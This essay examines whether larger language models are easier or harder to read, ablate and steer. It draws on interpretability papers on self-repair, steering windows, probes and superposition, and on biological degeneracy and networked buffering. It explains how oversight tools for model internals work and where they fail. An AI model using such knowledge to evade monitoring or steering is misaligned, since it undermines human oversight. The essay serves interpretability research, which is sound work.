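# Does scale make models' internals easier or harder to control and oversee?

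## What it means to read, remove and steer a model's internals

A large language model predicts the next word of a text by computing many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can read these numbers to see what the model represents, remove some of them, or steer the model by pushing them in a chosen direction while it runs. They do this to explain how a model works, and to monitor or change its behaviour without retraining it. They disagree about whether this gets easier or harder as models grow. One view is that it gets harder, because large networks, like living systems, may contain many different parts that can do the same job, which biologists call degeneracy. A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, also argues that the range of workable steering strengths narrows with size. There is also evidence that it gets easier. UC San Diego quotes its researchers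 Daniel Beaglehole, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues as observing that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". A third view is that size matters little compared with architecture, training and the quality of the tools. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports that ordinary architectural improvements raised the share of interpretable neurons in an image model's last layer from almost none to 99–100%, with model size and training data unchanged.

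### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to that vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

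Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads move information from one token position to another; the heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own vector. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time, through a large bank of neurons. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step at layer *l* as

z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

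where z is the residual stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output. After the last layer the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, a step known as final normalisation, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. This yields one score for every token in the vocabulary, the logit. A last function, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

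Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split the final logit into contributions from each component, provided the normalisation factor is held fixed. In a real run, removing one component changes the size of the whole stream, which slightly changes that factor and rescales the other components' contributions. Whatever a component adds also stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a change at layer 10 of a 40-layer model passes through 30 layers that can respond to it.

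### Removing a component

A researcher removes, or ablates, a component by replacing its output with other values while the model runs. The choice of values affects the result.

| Method | What goes in | What it does to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | Deletes everything, including what the component contributes on every input |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over a set of prompts | Deletes what varies between prompts, keeps what is constant |
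| Resample ablation | The component's output on another prompt, often a random one | Swaps one prompt's information for another's |
| Activation patching | The component's output on a prompt picked for a specific contrast | Changes only what differs between the two prompts |

The terms overlap, and resample ablation is often counted as a form of patching. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and that zeroing can push a model well outside the activations it normally produces. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal operation. Patching is the most precise of the four methods. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". When a model runs on this prompt, its activations represent many facts, including these: the text is English, it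 concerns a landmark, and the landmark is the Colosseum. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language, while activations from the Italian version of the original prompt do the reverse.

The direction of the patch also matters. Inserting activations from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary, while inserting normal activations into a run on the altered prompt tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit, in which component C works if either A or B works, to show how much the results can differ. Corrupting only A or only B has no effect because the other still supplies the right signal, so removing parts one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Restoring either one in an otherwise corrupted run reveals its role.

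Ablations also differ in strength. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies models judging statements true or false, and measures every intervention on a single scale, λ. It pairs each true statement with a false one. A dose of +1 leaves a neuron at its normal value, −1 gives it the value it takes on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron carries no information about which statement the model is processing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement is then a dose of −2, which puts it twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement would. On the false statement, zeroing is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the researcher meant to delete. So when nominally the same ablation impairs one model more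 than another, the first thing to check is whether both received the same dose.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component can influence the output in two ways. It can add a vector that directly raises the logit of the answer, and it can supply information that later components use. McGrath and colleagues separate these with definitions from causal inference. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when all downstream components can respond. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component is held at its value from the normal run. Ablation measures the total effect. The direct effect is calculated by measuring how far the vector that the component adds to the residual stream points along the output direction of the answer token.

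If nothing downstream depended on a head, the two numbers would agree. Often they don't, because later parts of the network make up some of the loss within the same run. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define this self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. In their example a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit. They replace its output with its output on unrelated text, which has a direct effect near zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. With no response from the rest of the network the logit would fall by 0.5. It falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the network restored 60% of what the head had supplied.

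For the same head, self-repair would be zero if the logit fell by the full 0.5. If the logit rose by 0.1, self-repair would be 0.6, more than the head ever contributed. If it fell by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage, meaning that later components performed worse without the head's output. The measure suits late components that contribute directly to the answer's logit. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers has large total effects but almost no direct effect, so for those layers the formula mostly measures the effect of later layers losing their inputs. The formula also doesn't separate the causes of recovery, so a change in the normalisation factor counts towards the 0.3 just as a response from another head does.

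### Steering

Steering leaves all components in place and adds something to the stream. The basic formula is

h' = h + αv

where h is the activation at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. The usual recipe for v, which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse mathematically, starts from two contrasting sets of prompts, for instance safe and malicious requests about code. The researcher runs both sets through the model, averages the activations at one layer for each set, and subtracts one average from the other.

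Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction belongs to a latent, and many latents match a recognisable concept. A researcher can add a latent's direction to the stream or clamp the latent at a fixed value. When Anthropic raised the activity of latents for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers.

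Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for a simplified transformer that, as the steering strength α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. They tested their predictions on eleven language models. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than tokens that belong to it, so over some range of α the target concept's tokens become more likely while unrelated tokens become less likely. Beyond that range, probability concentrates on the few tokens most strongly associated with the target and the text degenerates, so a larger α does not always produce more of the intended behaviour. The position of the peak also depends on the prompt, so a value of α that suits one input can be wrong for the next.

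### Reading

The standard reading tool is the probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and classifies a concept as present when the sum passes a threshold. Researchers fit the weights using activations recorded on prompts with and without the concept. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, fit a probe at every layer and combine the results, with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. They also use directions from the same procedure to steer the model. This is a useful check because a probe's success shows only that the information is available in the activations, not that the model uses it.

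*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) notes that most tools for detection and control have to be trained, since probes and steering vectors need labelled examples and an SAE needs a dictionary of directions. A researcher comparing a small model with a large one therefore usually has to build the tool twice. A poor result on the large model can then mean either that the model is hard to read or that its SAE is worse.

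### What "scale" can mean

"Larger" most often means more parameters, the adjustable weights of the network. But models with more parameters tend to differ in other ways that could each affect intervention. They may have more layers, so that more computation follows an intervention and can react to it. They may have a wider residual stream, which gives components more room to write without interfering with one another. They have often been trained on more data. They are also usually more capable, and some concerns are about capability alone. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats the idea that more capable systems are less steerable as a hypothesis to test. Developers also differ in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

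Comparisons between model families mix all of these. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered two models from Meta's Llama 3 series, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and three from Google's Gemma 2 series, with 2, 9 and 27 billion. The SAEs came from different makers, and the ones for Gemma were trained on versions of the models without instruction training. The steering layer was 41% of the way through the largest model and about 60% of the way through three of the others. McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of scale, architecture and training.

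Comparing models within one family helps, but differences can remain. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, steered both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models at layer 20 to match earlier work. That layer is 77% of the way through the smaller model, which has 26 layers, but 48% of the way through the larger one, which has 42.

The Pythia models are the cleanest material for comparing sizes because they all saw the same data, in the same order, for the same number of tokens. This is why Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used six of them, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. The ten most important heads for a task contribute different amounts in different models, so removing ten heads from each would do unequal damage. Gupta and colleagues instead removed heads in steps and compared all six models at the point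 where the lost direct contribution reached 0.5 logits. The comparison still doesn't fully isolate parameter count, because the larger models are also more capable and, with the number of tokens fixed, have had less data per parameter.

### What "easier to control" can mean

In the simplest sense, a model is easier to steer if a weaker intervention has the same effect. Comparing raw values of α between models is unreliable, because the length of v and the typical size of the activations differ. Beaglehole and colleagues found that suitable values vary by concept and by model. McKenzie and colleagues calibrated the strength for each latent so that a model's first attempt at an answer scored 30 out of 100 on average. This makes models comparable at equal impact, but the comparison no longer shows whether one model needed a weaker intervention than another.

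A second sense concerns the usable steering window, the range of strengths that change behaviour without making the output incoherent. Coherence can drop sharply above this range. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B at its first sixteen layers and found that 20% of responses passed a coherence threshold at a steering strength of α = 3, compared with about 1% at α = 5. A model that needs a smaller dose can also have a narrower window. Suppose one model changes its behaviour at α = 1 and breaks down at 1.5, while another changes at 4 and breaks down at 12. The first needs a quarter of the dose but leaves the operator far less room for error.

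Control can also mean how many behaviours respond to steering at all. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) counts 5 of 23 concepts as steerable in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 9 of 23 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one, with no gain between 2.8 and 6.9 billion. It treats a concept as steerable if a score that predicts the effect of steering clears a threshold, so the count is partly a forecast. The result also depends a good deal on which behaviours are tested. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that adding the vector produced the reverse of the intended effect.

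Steering also has side effects. Yang and colleagues scored 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, on how strongly the target concept appeared and on changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusals and bias. On both models, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without doing more damage elsewhere. A study that reports only how strongly the concept appears can rate a model as highly controllable even when steering makes its output worse in most other respects.

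The last sense is predictability, meaning whether an operator who knows what a vector does at one strength can predict what it will do at another. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors in which each vector steers towards one task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated one. The single vector shows that increasing α can change the kind of effect as well as its size. Because Hewitt built these vectors to behave this way, the results don't show how often vectors made in the ordinary way do the same.

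## The case that larger networks resist intervention: the argument from biology

Living systems often keep working after they lose a part. Yeast cells can lose many of their genes with only subtle effects, and people with brain damage can recover movements through intact pathways. Biologists explain much of this by overlap, meaning that several different parts can do the same job. If language models have the same kind of overlap, and more of it as they grow, removing a component from a large model would change little. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the component did nothing.

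Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally's *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001) reviews examples from molecules to whole populations to show that degeneracy, the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function, is widespread in biology. The argument that larger models will resist control rests on this observation and an additional claim about size.

### Redundancy and degeneracy

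Edelman and Gally define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. Redundancy means having several copies of the same element. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* illustrates the difference with boats. A boat with two engines has redundant propulsion, and a boat with sails and oars has degenerate propulsion. Contaminated fuel can stop both engines, but the oars still work when there is no wind for the sails.

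The genetic code is the standard biological example. DNA has four bases, and a sequence of three bases specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. As *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* points out, this gives 4³ = 64 possible triplets for only 20 amino acids, so several triplets often encode the same one. CTT and CTC both encode leucine, so a mutation that changes CTT to CTC leaves the protein's sequence unchanged without the cell having to detect the mutation or react to it.

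Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, use a stricter definition. They call parts degenerate only if each has several functions and they share some but not all of them. Such parts can substitute for each other only in some conditions. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, gives the example of glucose, which cells can process through either of two chemical pathways, glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway. Each pathway can substitute for the other if necessary, but their overall effects on metabolism differ.

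The stricter definition fits language models better than the genetic code does, because one attention head or neuron can contribute to many unrelated kinds of text. Two heads might both help identify the subject of a sentence but otherwise have nothing in common.

### Different circuits with the same behaviour

The best-known neural example is a small circuit in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters that produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of activity. Bernard (2023) describes the circuit in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*. One anterior burster neuron and two pyloric dilator neurons, which are electrically connected to it, set the pace. These pacemakers inhibit two types of follower neuron: one lateral pyloric neuron and five to eight pyloric neurons. The lateral pyloric neuron in turn inhibits the dilator neurons.

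Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated versions of this circuit in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). Bernard reproduces two of them. Their voltage traces look almost the same, with the same neurons firing in the same order at the same pace. Yet the two circuits differ widely in the strength of their synapses and in their ion channels, the pores that let electrical current through a cell's membrane. Recordings from live animals also show the same rhythm, although the circuits vary from one animal to the next. These differences can show up under stress, as when the temperature rises and the rhythm stays stable in some animals but not in others.

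Bernard uses the circuit to explain why the same intervention can have different effects in different animals. Suppose a researcher gives several animals a drug that blocks one potassium current. The drug weakens the rhythm in circuits that rely on that current but may do nothing in circuits that barely use it. If it halves the strength of the rhythm in half of the animals and has no effect in the rest, the average reduction is 25%, although no animal had a reduction of that size.

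This is good evidence that very different circuits can behave alike, but weaker evidence that any one circuit can withstand damage, because the simulated circuits were separate networks and neither lost a part. Their closest counterpart in AI is a pair of separately trained models that answer the same questions equally well using different internal arrangements. An ablation that disables a behaviour in one could leave it intact in the other. Findings from a small model might therefore not apply to a large one, but that wouldn't make the large model harder to control for a researcher who had studied it directly.

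### Losing a gene or part of the brain

Knockout experiments come closer to ablation, because geneticists delete a gene from an organism and observe what changes. Bernard notes that systematic knockouts in single-celled organisms can have only subtle effects, though some genes are indispensable. Duplicate genes explain only part of this robustness. Whitacre and Bender cite an estimate that more than half of genes' robustness to mutation comes from distributed responses involving many other genes. For single-gene knockouts in yeast, they put the share at roughly half.

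Sometimes it is clear which genes can substitute for each other. Yeast has a family of genes for adhesins, proteins that normally have different roles in the organism's development. According to Whitacre, these proteins can perform each other's functions when the cell changes how much of each one it makes. This kind of compensation therefore depends on regulation, because a substitute protein is of little use if the cell doesn't make enough of it.

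A gene knockout with no visible effect doesn't prove that anything compensated, because the gene may not matter in the conditions of the experiment. Ablation results are ambiguous in the same way. If removing an attention head changes nothing, other components may have compensated for it, or the head may have had no role in the task.

Removing several parts at once helps to tell these apart. Damage to two brain areas can cause a larger deficit than the sum of the deficits from damaging each one alone. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) attributes this to degeneracy. Suppose that either of two areas can support reading. A patient who loses one of them still reads normally, but a patient who loses both can't read at all. Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit is similar, in that component C works if either A or B works. Removing two heads that have no role in the task would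 have no effect, so a large joint effect is a sign of overlap. It doesn't show whether the surviving part changed what it was doing or had been doing the job all along.

The time allowed for recovery also matters. A drug that blocks a current acts on the circuit as it is. But Bernard also considers a lateral pyloric neuron that gradually stops making the channels for that current, in which case the circuit could keep its rhythm by shifting to a configuration that doesn't need the current. Both cases are thought experiments, and they illustrate how the lasting effect of a loss can differ from its immediate effect, since an animal has time to adjust the rest of the circuit. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, describe a similar recovery from brain damage, in which a pathway that normally does something else takes over a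 movement that the damaged area used to produce.

### Networked buffering

If the yeast estimates are right and half of the robustness doesn't come from duplicate genes, genes with quite different functions must somehow contribute. Whitacre and Bender propose that they do so through chains of partial overlap, which they call networked buffering.

Suppose, for example, that some of a restaurant's staff can cook or wait tables, and the rest can wait tables or run the till. If a cashier goes home ill, a waiter can move to the till and a spare cook can take over the tables, so a surplus in the kitchen makes up for a shortage at the till even though none of the cooks can run it. Suppose instead that the restaurant had hired two groups with no skills in common, one to cook and wash up and the other to wait tables and run the till. The staff within each group could replace one another completely,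 but a spare cook would be no help when a cashier was missing.

Whitacre and Bender tested the mechanism in a computer model of genes and proteins. Each gene produces one protein, and each protein can bind to two kinds of target molecule. In the redundant version, any two proteins share both targets or neither, while in the degenerate version they share one or none. The proteins' total capabilities are the same in both versions. Whitacre and Bender deleted genes, let the remaining proteins shift between their targets, and counted how many combinations of deletions each version could survive.

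The degenerate systems survived more combinations, and their advantage grew as the systems got larger. Whitacre and Bender then repeated the experiment but allowed only proteins that shared a function with the deleted ones to respond. The redundant systems did as well as before, but the degenerate systems fell to their level. About half of the degenerate systems' robustness had therefore come from proteins that shared no function with the deleted ones.

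Most of the individual changes were small, which Whitacre and Bender say would make them hard to detect in practice. A researcher looking for the backup of a deleted gene in such a system might find slight shifts in many genes rather than a single backup. Systems with a little spare capacity spread their responses over more proteins, but spare capacity beyond about 2% made little further difference.

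The simulation is the most direct support in this literature for a link between size and robustness, but it is a very simple model, built so that proteins always move to where they are needed. Whitacre and Bender discuss a case from ecology that shows how much this assumption matters. Decades of theory and simulation suggested that adding species and interactions should make an ecosystem less stable, while field evidence suggested the opposite. Michio Kondoh resolved the conflict with a model in which species have many possible food sources and switch between them as supplies change. Without the switching, adding species and connections made the modeled ecosystem less stable. So a larger system isn't automatically more robust, and it matters whether its parts can change what they do.

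### From biology to large models

Applied to artificial networks, the argument runs as follows.

1. A larger network has more parts, and therefore more parts whose functions partly overlap.
2. When an intervention removes or alters one part, others with overlapping functions can supply what is missing.
3. So as networks grow, a single intervention changes behaviour less, and its effect becomes a worse guide to what the part normally does.

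One reason to take the argument from biology seriously is that no designer assigns functions to a language model's components, just as none does in an evolved system. Edelman and Gally proposed that systems designed by people lack components with several overlapping functions. Whitacre explains that planners usually give each component a single job, remove unnecessary interactions so that cause and effect are easy to trace, and add backups deliberately in predictable places. Engineers choose how many layers and heads a transformer has, but training determines what each head and neuron does, and nothing in ordinary training requires one component to have one function.

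According to Whitacre and Bender, networked buffering requires parts that can do more than one thing and whose abilities partly overlap, conditions they consider "neither demanding nor rare". It would be surprising if a network with thousands of attention heads and millions of neurons had no overlap of this kind.

It is less certain that larger networks have more overlap. A small network with 100 parts covering 50 functions and a large one with 1,000 parts covering 500 both average two parts per function, so losing one part of a pair leaves one behind in either network. Larger language models can do more than smaller ones, which suggests that at least some of their additional parts serve new functions. Overlap increases only if the number of parts grows faster than the number of functions, and whether it does is an empirical question.

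Networked buffering partly answers this objection. Even with two parts per function, a larger network has more chains through which spare capacity in one place can make up for a shortage in another. This may be why the advantage of Whitacre and Bender's degenerate systems grew with size even though the mix of local and distributed compensation hardly changed. But this buffering works only if parts respond to shortages elsewhere, so overlap alone isn't enough.

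A single intervention would also have less effect in a larger network simply because it changes a smaller share of the model. One head is 1% of the heads in a model with 100 and 0.1% in a model with 1,000, so removing one would usually do less damage to the larger model even if no two heads had anything in common. A fair comparison has to remove an equal contribution from each model, as Gupta and colleagues did with the Pythia models. If the larger model still changes less, this dilution can't be the reason.

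### Measuring degeneracy

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed a way to put a number on overlap in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999). Kocaoglu and Alexander give their formula for the degeneracy of a network X with respect to its output O as

D(X; O) = Σₖ [ ⟨MI(Xᵏ; O)⟩ − (k/n) · MI(X; O) ], with k running from 1 to n

where n is the number of units and Xᵏ is a group of k of them. MI stands for mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another. To calculate D, a researcher

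- picks a group of k units, injects random noise into them, and measures the mutual information between the group and the output,
- repeats this for every group of the same size and takes the average, which is what the angle brackets mean,
- subtracts k/n of the mutual information between the whole network and the output, which is the amount to expect if information simply grew in proportion to the size of the group,
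- does the same for every group size and adds up the results.

D is high when small groups of units influence the output more than their share of the network would suggest. The noise is necessary because mutual information measures how strongly two things vary together, but not which one affects the other. If the researcher supplies the variation, any effect must start where the noise was added.

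A simple example is a network of two units, A and B, each either on or off. In the first case, the output is two lights, with A controlling one and B the other. Switching A on and off at random puts 1 bit of information into the output, and so does switching B. Switching both puts in 2 bits. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − ½ × 2 = 0. For k = 2, the two terms are equal by definition, so they cancel. D is therefore 0, as it should be, since A and B share no function.

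Now suppose there is one light, which is on if A or B is on, and that a unit stays off when the researcher isn't perturbing it. If the researcher switches only A at random, A completely determines the light, so their mutual information is 1 bit. The same is true of B. When both switch at random, the light is on three quarters of the time, and its mutual information with the pair is 0.81 bits. D is therefore 1 − ½ × 0.81, or about 0.59, which reflects the fact that either unit can turn on the light by itself.

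But if the unperturbed unit stays on, the light is on whatever the other unit does. Each unit alone then has 0 bits of mutual information with the output, the pair still has 0.81, and D is about −0.41. This case most resembles a knockout with no visible effect, because B already keeps the light on and changing A makes no difference. Yet the formula gives its lowest value here. The resting state wouldn't matter in a network that only adds up its inputs, but neural networks contain many components that behave like switches. Kocaoglu and Alexander also found negative values in some of their simulated networks, though the averages stayed above zero, and they write that the biological meaning of a negative value is unclear.

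Tononi, Sporns and Edelman's related measure, redundancy, is the sum of the mutual information between each unit and the output, minus the mutual information between the whole network and the output. In the smallest possible network, with two units, degeneracy (D) is exactly half the redundancy, so the two measures can't distinguish a pair of copies from a pair of different parts.

Research with these measures has so far produced little evidence about size. Whitacre reports that degeneracy rises with complexity in simulated neural networks, but complexity in that work means the combination of specialised parts with close integration between them, not the number of units. The finding therefore doesn't imply that larger networks are more degenerate.

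Kocaoglu and Alexander studied random Boolean networks, in which each unit is on or off and updates by a logical rule such as "on if unit 2 or unit 3 is on". Their networks had 10 units, comparable to earlier studies. They cut connections step by step and measured degeneracy after each cut. At first, degeneracy appeared to rise as they cut more, although cutting connections should remove alternative routes. This was probably because a unit with no connections stays constant, and the measure doesn't distinguish a constant output from a well-protected one. When they gave every unit a 5% chance of flipping at random, so that none stayed constant, degeneracy fell as they cut connections.

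They also found that degeneracy was highest with moderate damage, when they had cut roughly 10 to 20% of the network and were perturbing about half of the units. They suggest that with less damage the primary structures still work, so the backups stay hidden, and that heavier damage destroys the backups too. If language models are similar, removing one head at a time could miss most of the overlap.

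An attempt to scale the networks up to 100 units failed. A group of 100 on-or-off units has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states, and a simulation would need at least that many steps to visit each one. Estimates of entropy, which are needed to calculate mutual information, stopped rising once more than about 20 units were perturbed. The paper concludes that the calculation isn't feasible "for even moderately sized networks". The residual stream of a small language model has hundreds of dimensions at every token, and each can take many more than two values. So researchers can't use the original measure to check whether larger language models are more degenerate, and have to rely on indirect evidence from ablations.

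### How well the analogy fits a trained model

A system can withstand the loss of a part in at least three ways, and the biological examples mix them.

| | What happens after the loss | Biological example | Possible in a model with frozen weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive redundancy | Other parts were already doing the job and carry on unchanged | A mutation that leaves the amino acid the same | Yes |
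| Same-run compensation | Other parts immediately change their output | Proteins that shift to other targets in Whitacre and Bender's simulation | Yes, in later layers |
| Relearning | The system changes its own connections or settings over time | A pyloric circuit that shifts to a new configuration | No, only with further training |

In the first of these terms, "redundancy" has a loose meaning, since the parts that keep working needn't be identical to the one that was lost.

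Whether a transformer shows passive redundancy depends partly on what the researcher measures. Suppose two heads each add 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and no other component responds when one is removed. The logit then falls by the full 0.5, but if the correct token was 3 logits ahead of its nearest rival, it is still about 2.5 ahead and the model gives the same answer. A researcher who counted only correct answers would miss the drop in the logit. More capable models often have larger margins on easy questions, so they can look more robust to ablation even if no component compensates. Passive redundancy can also protect the logit itself when a later component needs a signal from only one of two sources, as in the toy circuit with A, B and C.

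Same-run compensation is closer to what Whitacre and Bender had in mind, but transformers limit it. Their proteins can all respond to one another, whereas heads in the same layer of a transformer work in parallel and can't react to each other's removal. Adjustments can only pass from earlier layers to later ones, so few layers can respond to a change near the end of the model. If networked buffering occurs in transformers, the number of layers after the intervention should matter at least as much as the number of parameters. Generation loosens this limit somewhat, because each new word becomes part of the input, and early layers then process text that the intervention has already affected.

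The proteins in the simulation also move to whatever work is left undone, but an attention head has no such tendency built in. It computes a fixed function of its input, so its output changes only if the loss of another component changes that input. For the change to help, the head has to produce more of the right signal when that signal is missing from the stream. Training could produce such heads, for example if a head learned to produce less when an earlier one had already supplied the answer. The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda measured shows that later components make up for some losses, but not whether they do so through anything like a chain of reassignments.

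The analogy is weakest for relearning. A yeast cell can change how much of each protein it makes, and a brain can alter its connections for months after an injury, but a language model's weights are frozen while it is in use. If an ablation or a steering vector works on a given prompt today, the model can't gradually adapt so that it fails on the same prompt next month. Further training can, however, restore an ability that a developer had removed, because it adjusts any weights that reduce the error, including those in parts of the network that had nothing to do with the original behaviour. Recovery is therefore a concern for developers who want to delete a dangerous capability permanently, but not for researchers running a temporary ablation.

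Another common objection is that evolution favours organisms that survive damage, while training doesn't favour models that survive ablation. Ordinary training only rewards good predictions from the intact network. Dropout is an exception, because it switches off random units during training and so rewards models that can manage without them. The objection is fair, but it isn't decisive. Whitacre and Bender don't claim that organisms evolved degeneracy for robustness, and they think much of it arose passively. Overlap could arise the same way in a language model, if several components learned partly similar functions because each slightly improved the predictions. But without selection for robustness, nothing protects the overlap. If a duplicated function takes up capacity that the model could use to predict something else, training will tend to repurpose that capacity.

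The biological argument applies better to ablation than to steering. Knockouts and lesions remove a component, and a backup can then take over its function. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, which all later components read. Suppose that ten heads can each make a model answer in French when the stream indicates that the user writes in French. Removing one head may change nothing. But a steering vector that makes the stream indicate Italian instead affects all ten at once, so their redundancy doesn't protect against it. Later components could resist steering only by cancelling or ignoring the added vector, and redundancy gives no reason to expect them to do either.

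## The case that larger models are easier to control, and the case that size decides little

The argument from biology does not settle how size affects steering. Some researchers expect larger models to be easier to steer because they can represent more concepts and keep them further apart, which would give an operator more concepts to find and cleaner directions to steer along. Others think size is a minor factor compared with the choice of behaviour, method and training.

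### Concepts as directions

The usual methods of reading and steering both rely on the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes it as the idea that models encode high-level concepts, such as place, time and truth, as directions in activation space. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states it formally for a concept that is either present or absent: adding a positive multiple of the concept's direction to the activation, which is what steering does, must make the concept more probable.

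*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of claims. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two of them. Linear representation means that an activation is a weighted sum

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

where each z is the strength of one feature (a property of the text, such as being about cats) and each a is that feature's vector. Linear accessibility means that for each feature there is also a probe vector b, whose dot product with f recovers z. Linear representation makes steering possible, and linear accessibility makes simple probes possible.

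The vector used to read a feature can differ from the one used to steer it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). A probe that points along the cat vector also gives a reading of 0.6 on happy texts. But a probe of (1, −0.75) gives 1 for cat and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for happy, so it separates the two features even though their vectors overlap. A researcher who trains a good probe can therefore avoid some of the interference that steering along the cat vector would still cause.

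Not every concept fits this description. Shi, Li and colleagues note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that some quantities in language models vary along curves and that some concepts take up several dimensions. No one knows how common these exceptions are.

### Superposition

A space with 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model needs many more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can fit in more features by letting their directions overlap, which causes some interference. This overlap, called superposition, works because most features are absent from any given text.

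Shi and colleagues give an example of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, and reading along each of the others gives −½. A decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers all three values exactly. But if all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

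Extra width should reduce the interference. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is a standard measure of their overlap. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The calculation for two random directions in d dimensions is as follows.

1. Rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other direction.
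2. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d.
3. In high dimensions the coordinates follow a bell curve almost exactly, and the mean absolute value of a bell curve centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation.

The mean absolute cosine is therefore about √(2/(πd)), so quadrupling the width from d = 2,048 to d = 8,192 halves the typical overlap from 0.018 to 0.009.

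In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found roughly this trend in real models, using four open families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured overlaps between the vectors that the final matrix uses to score each token, and the mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/d. This is good evidence for the geometry, but a model's vocabulary doesn't have to grow with its width. The test therefore held the number of features nearly constant, and growth in that number is what would most likely spoil the benefit.

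### Why extra width might not help

Larger models probably store more features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that internet text contains a long tail of useful concepts, so a model with more capacity will use it to represent more of them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) starts from a similar hypothesis about GPT-4. That paper also found, according to the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), that larger language models need sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with more latents to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active latents is fixed.

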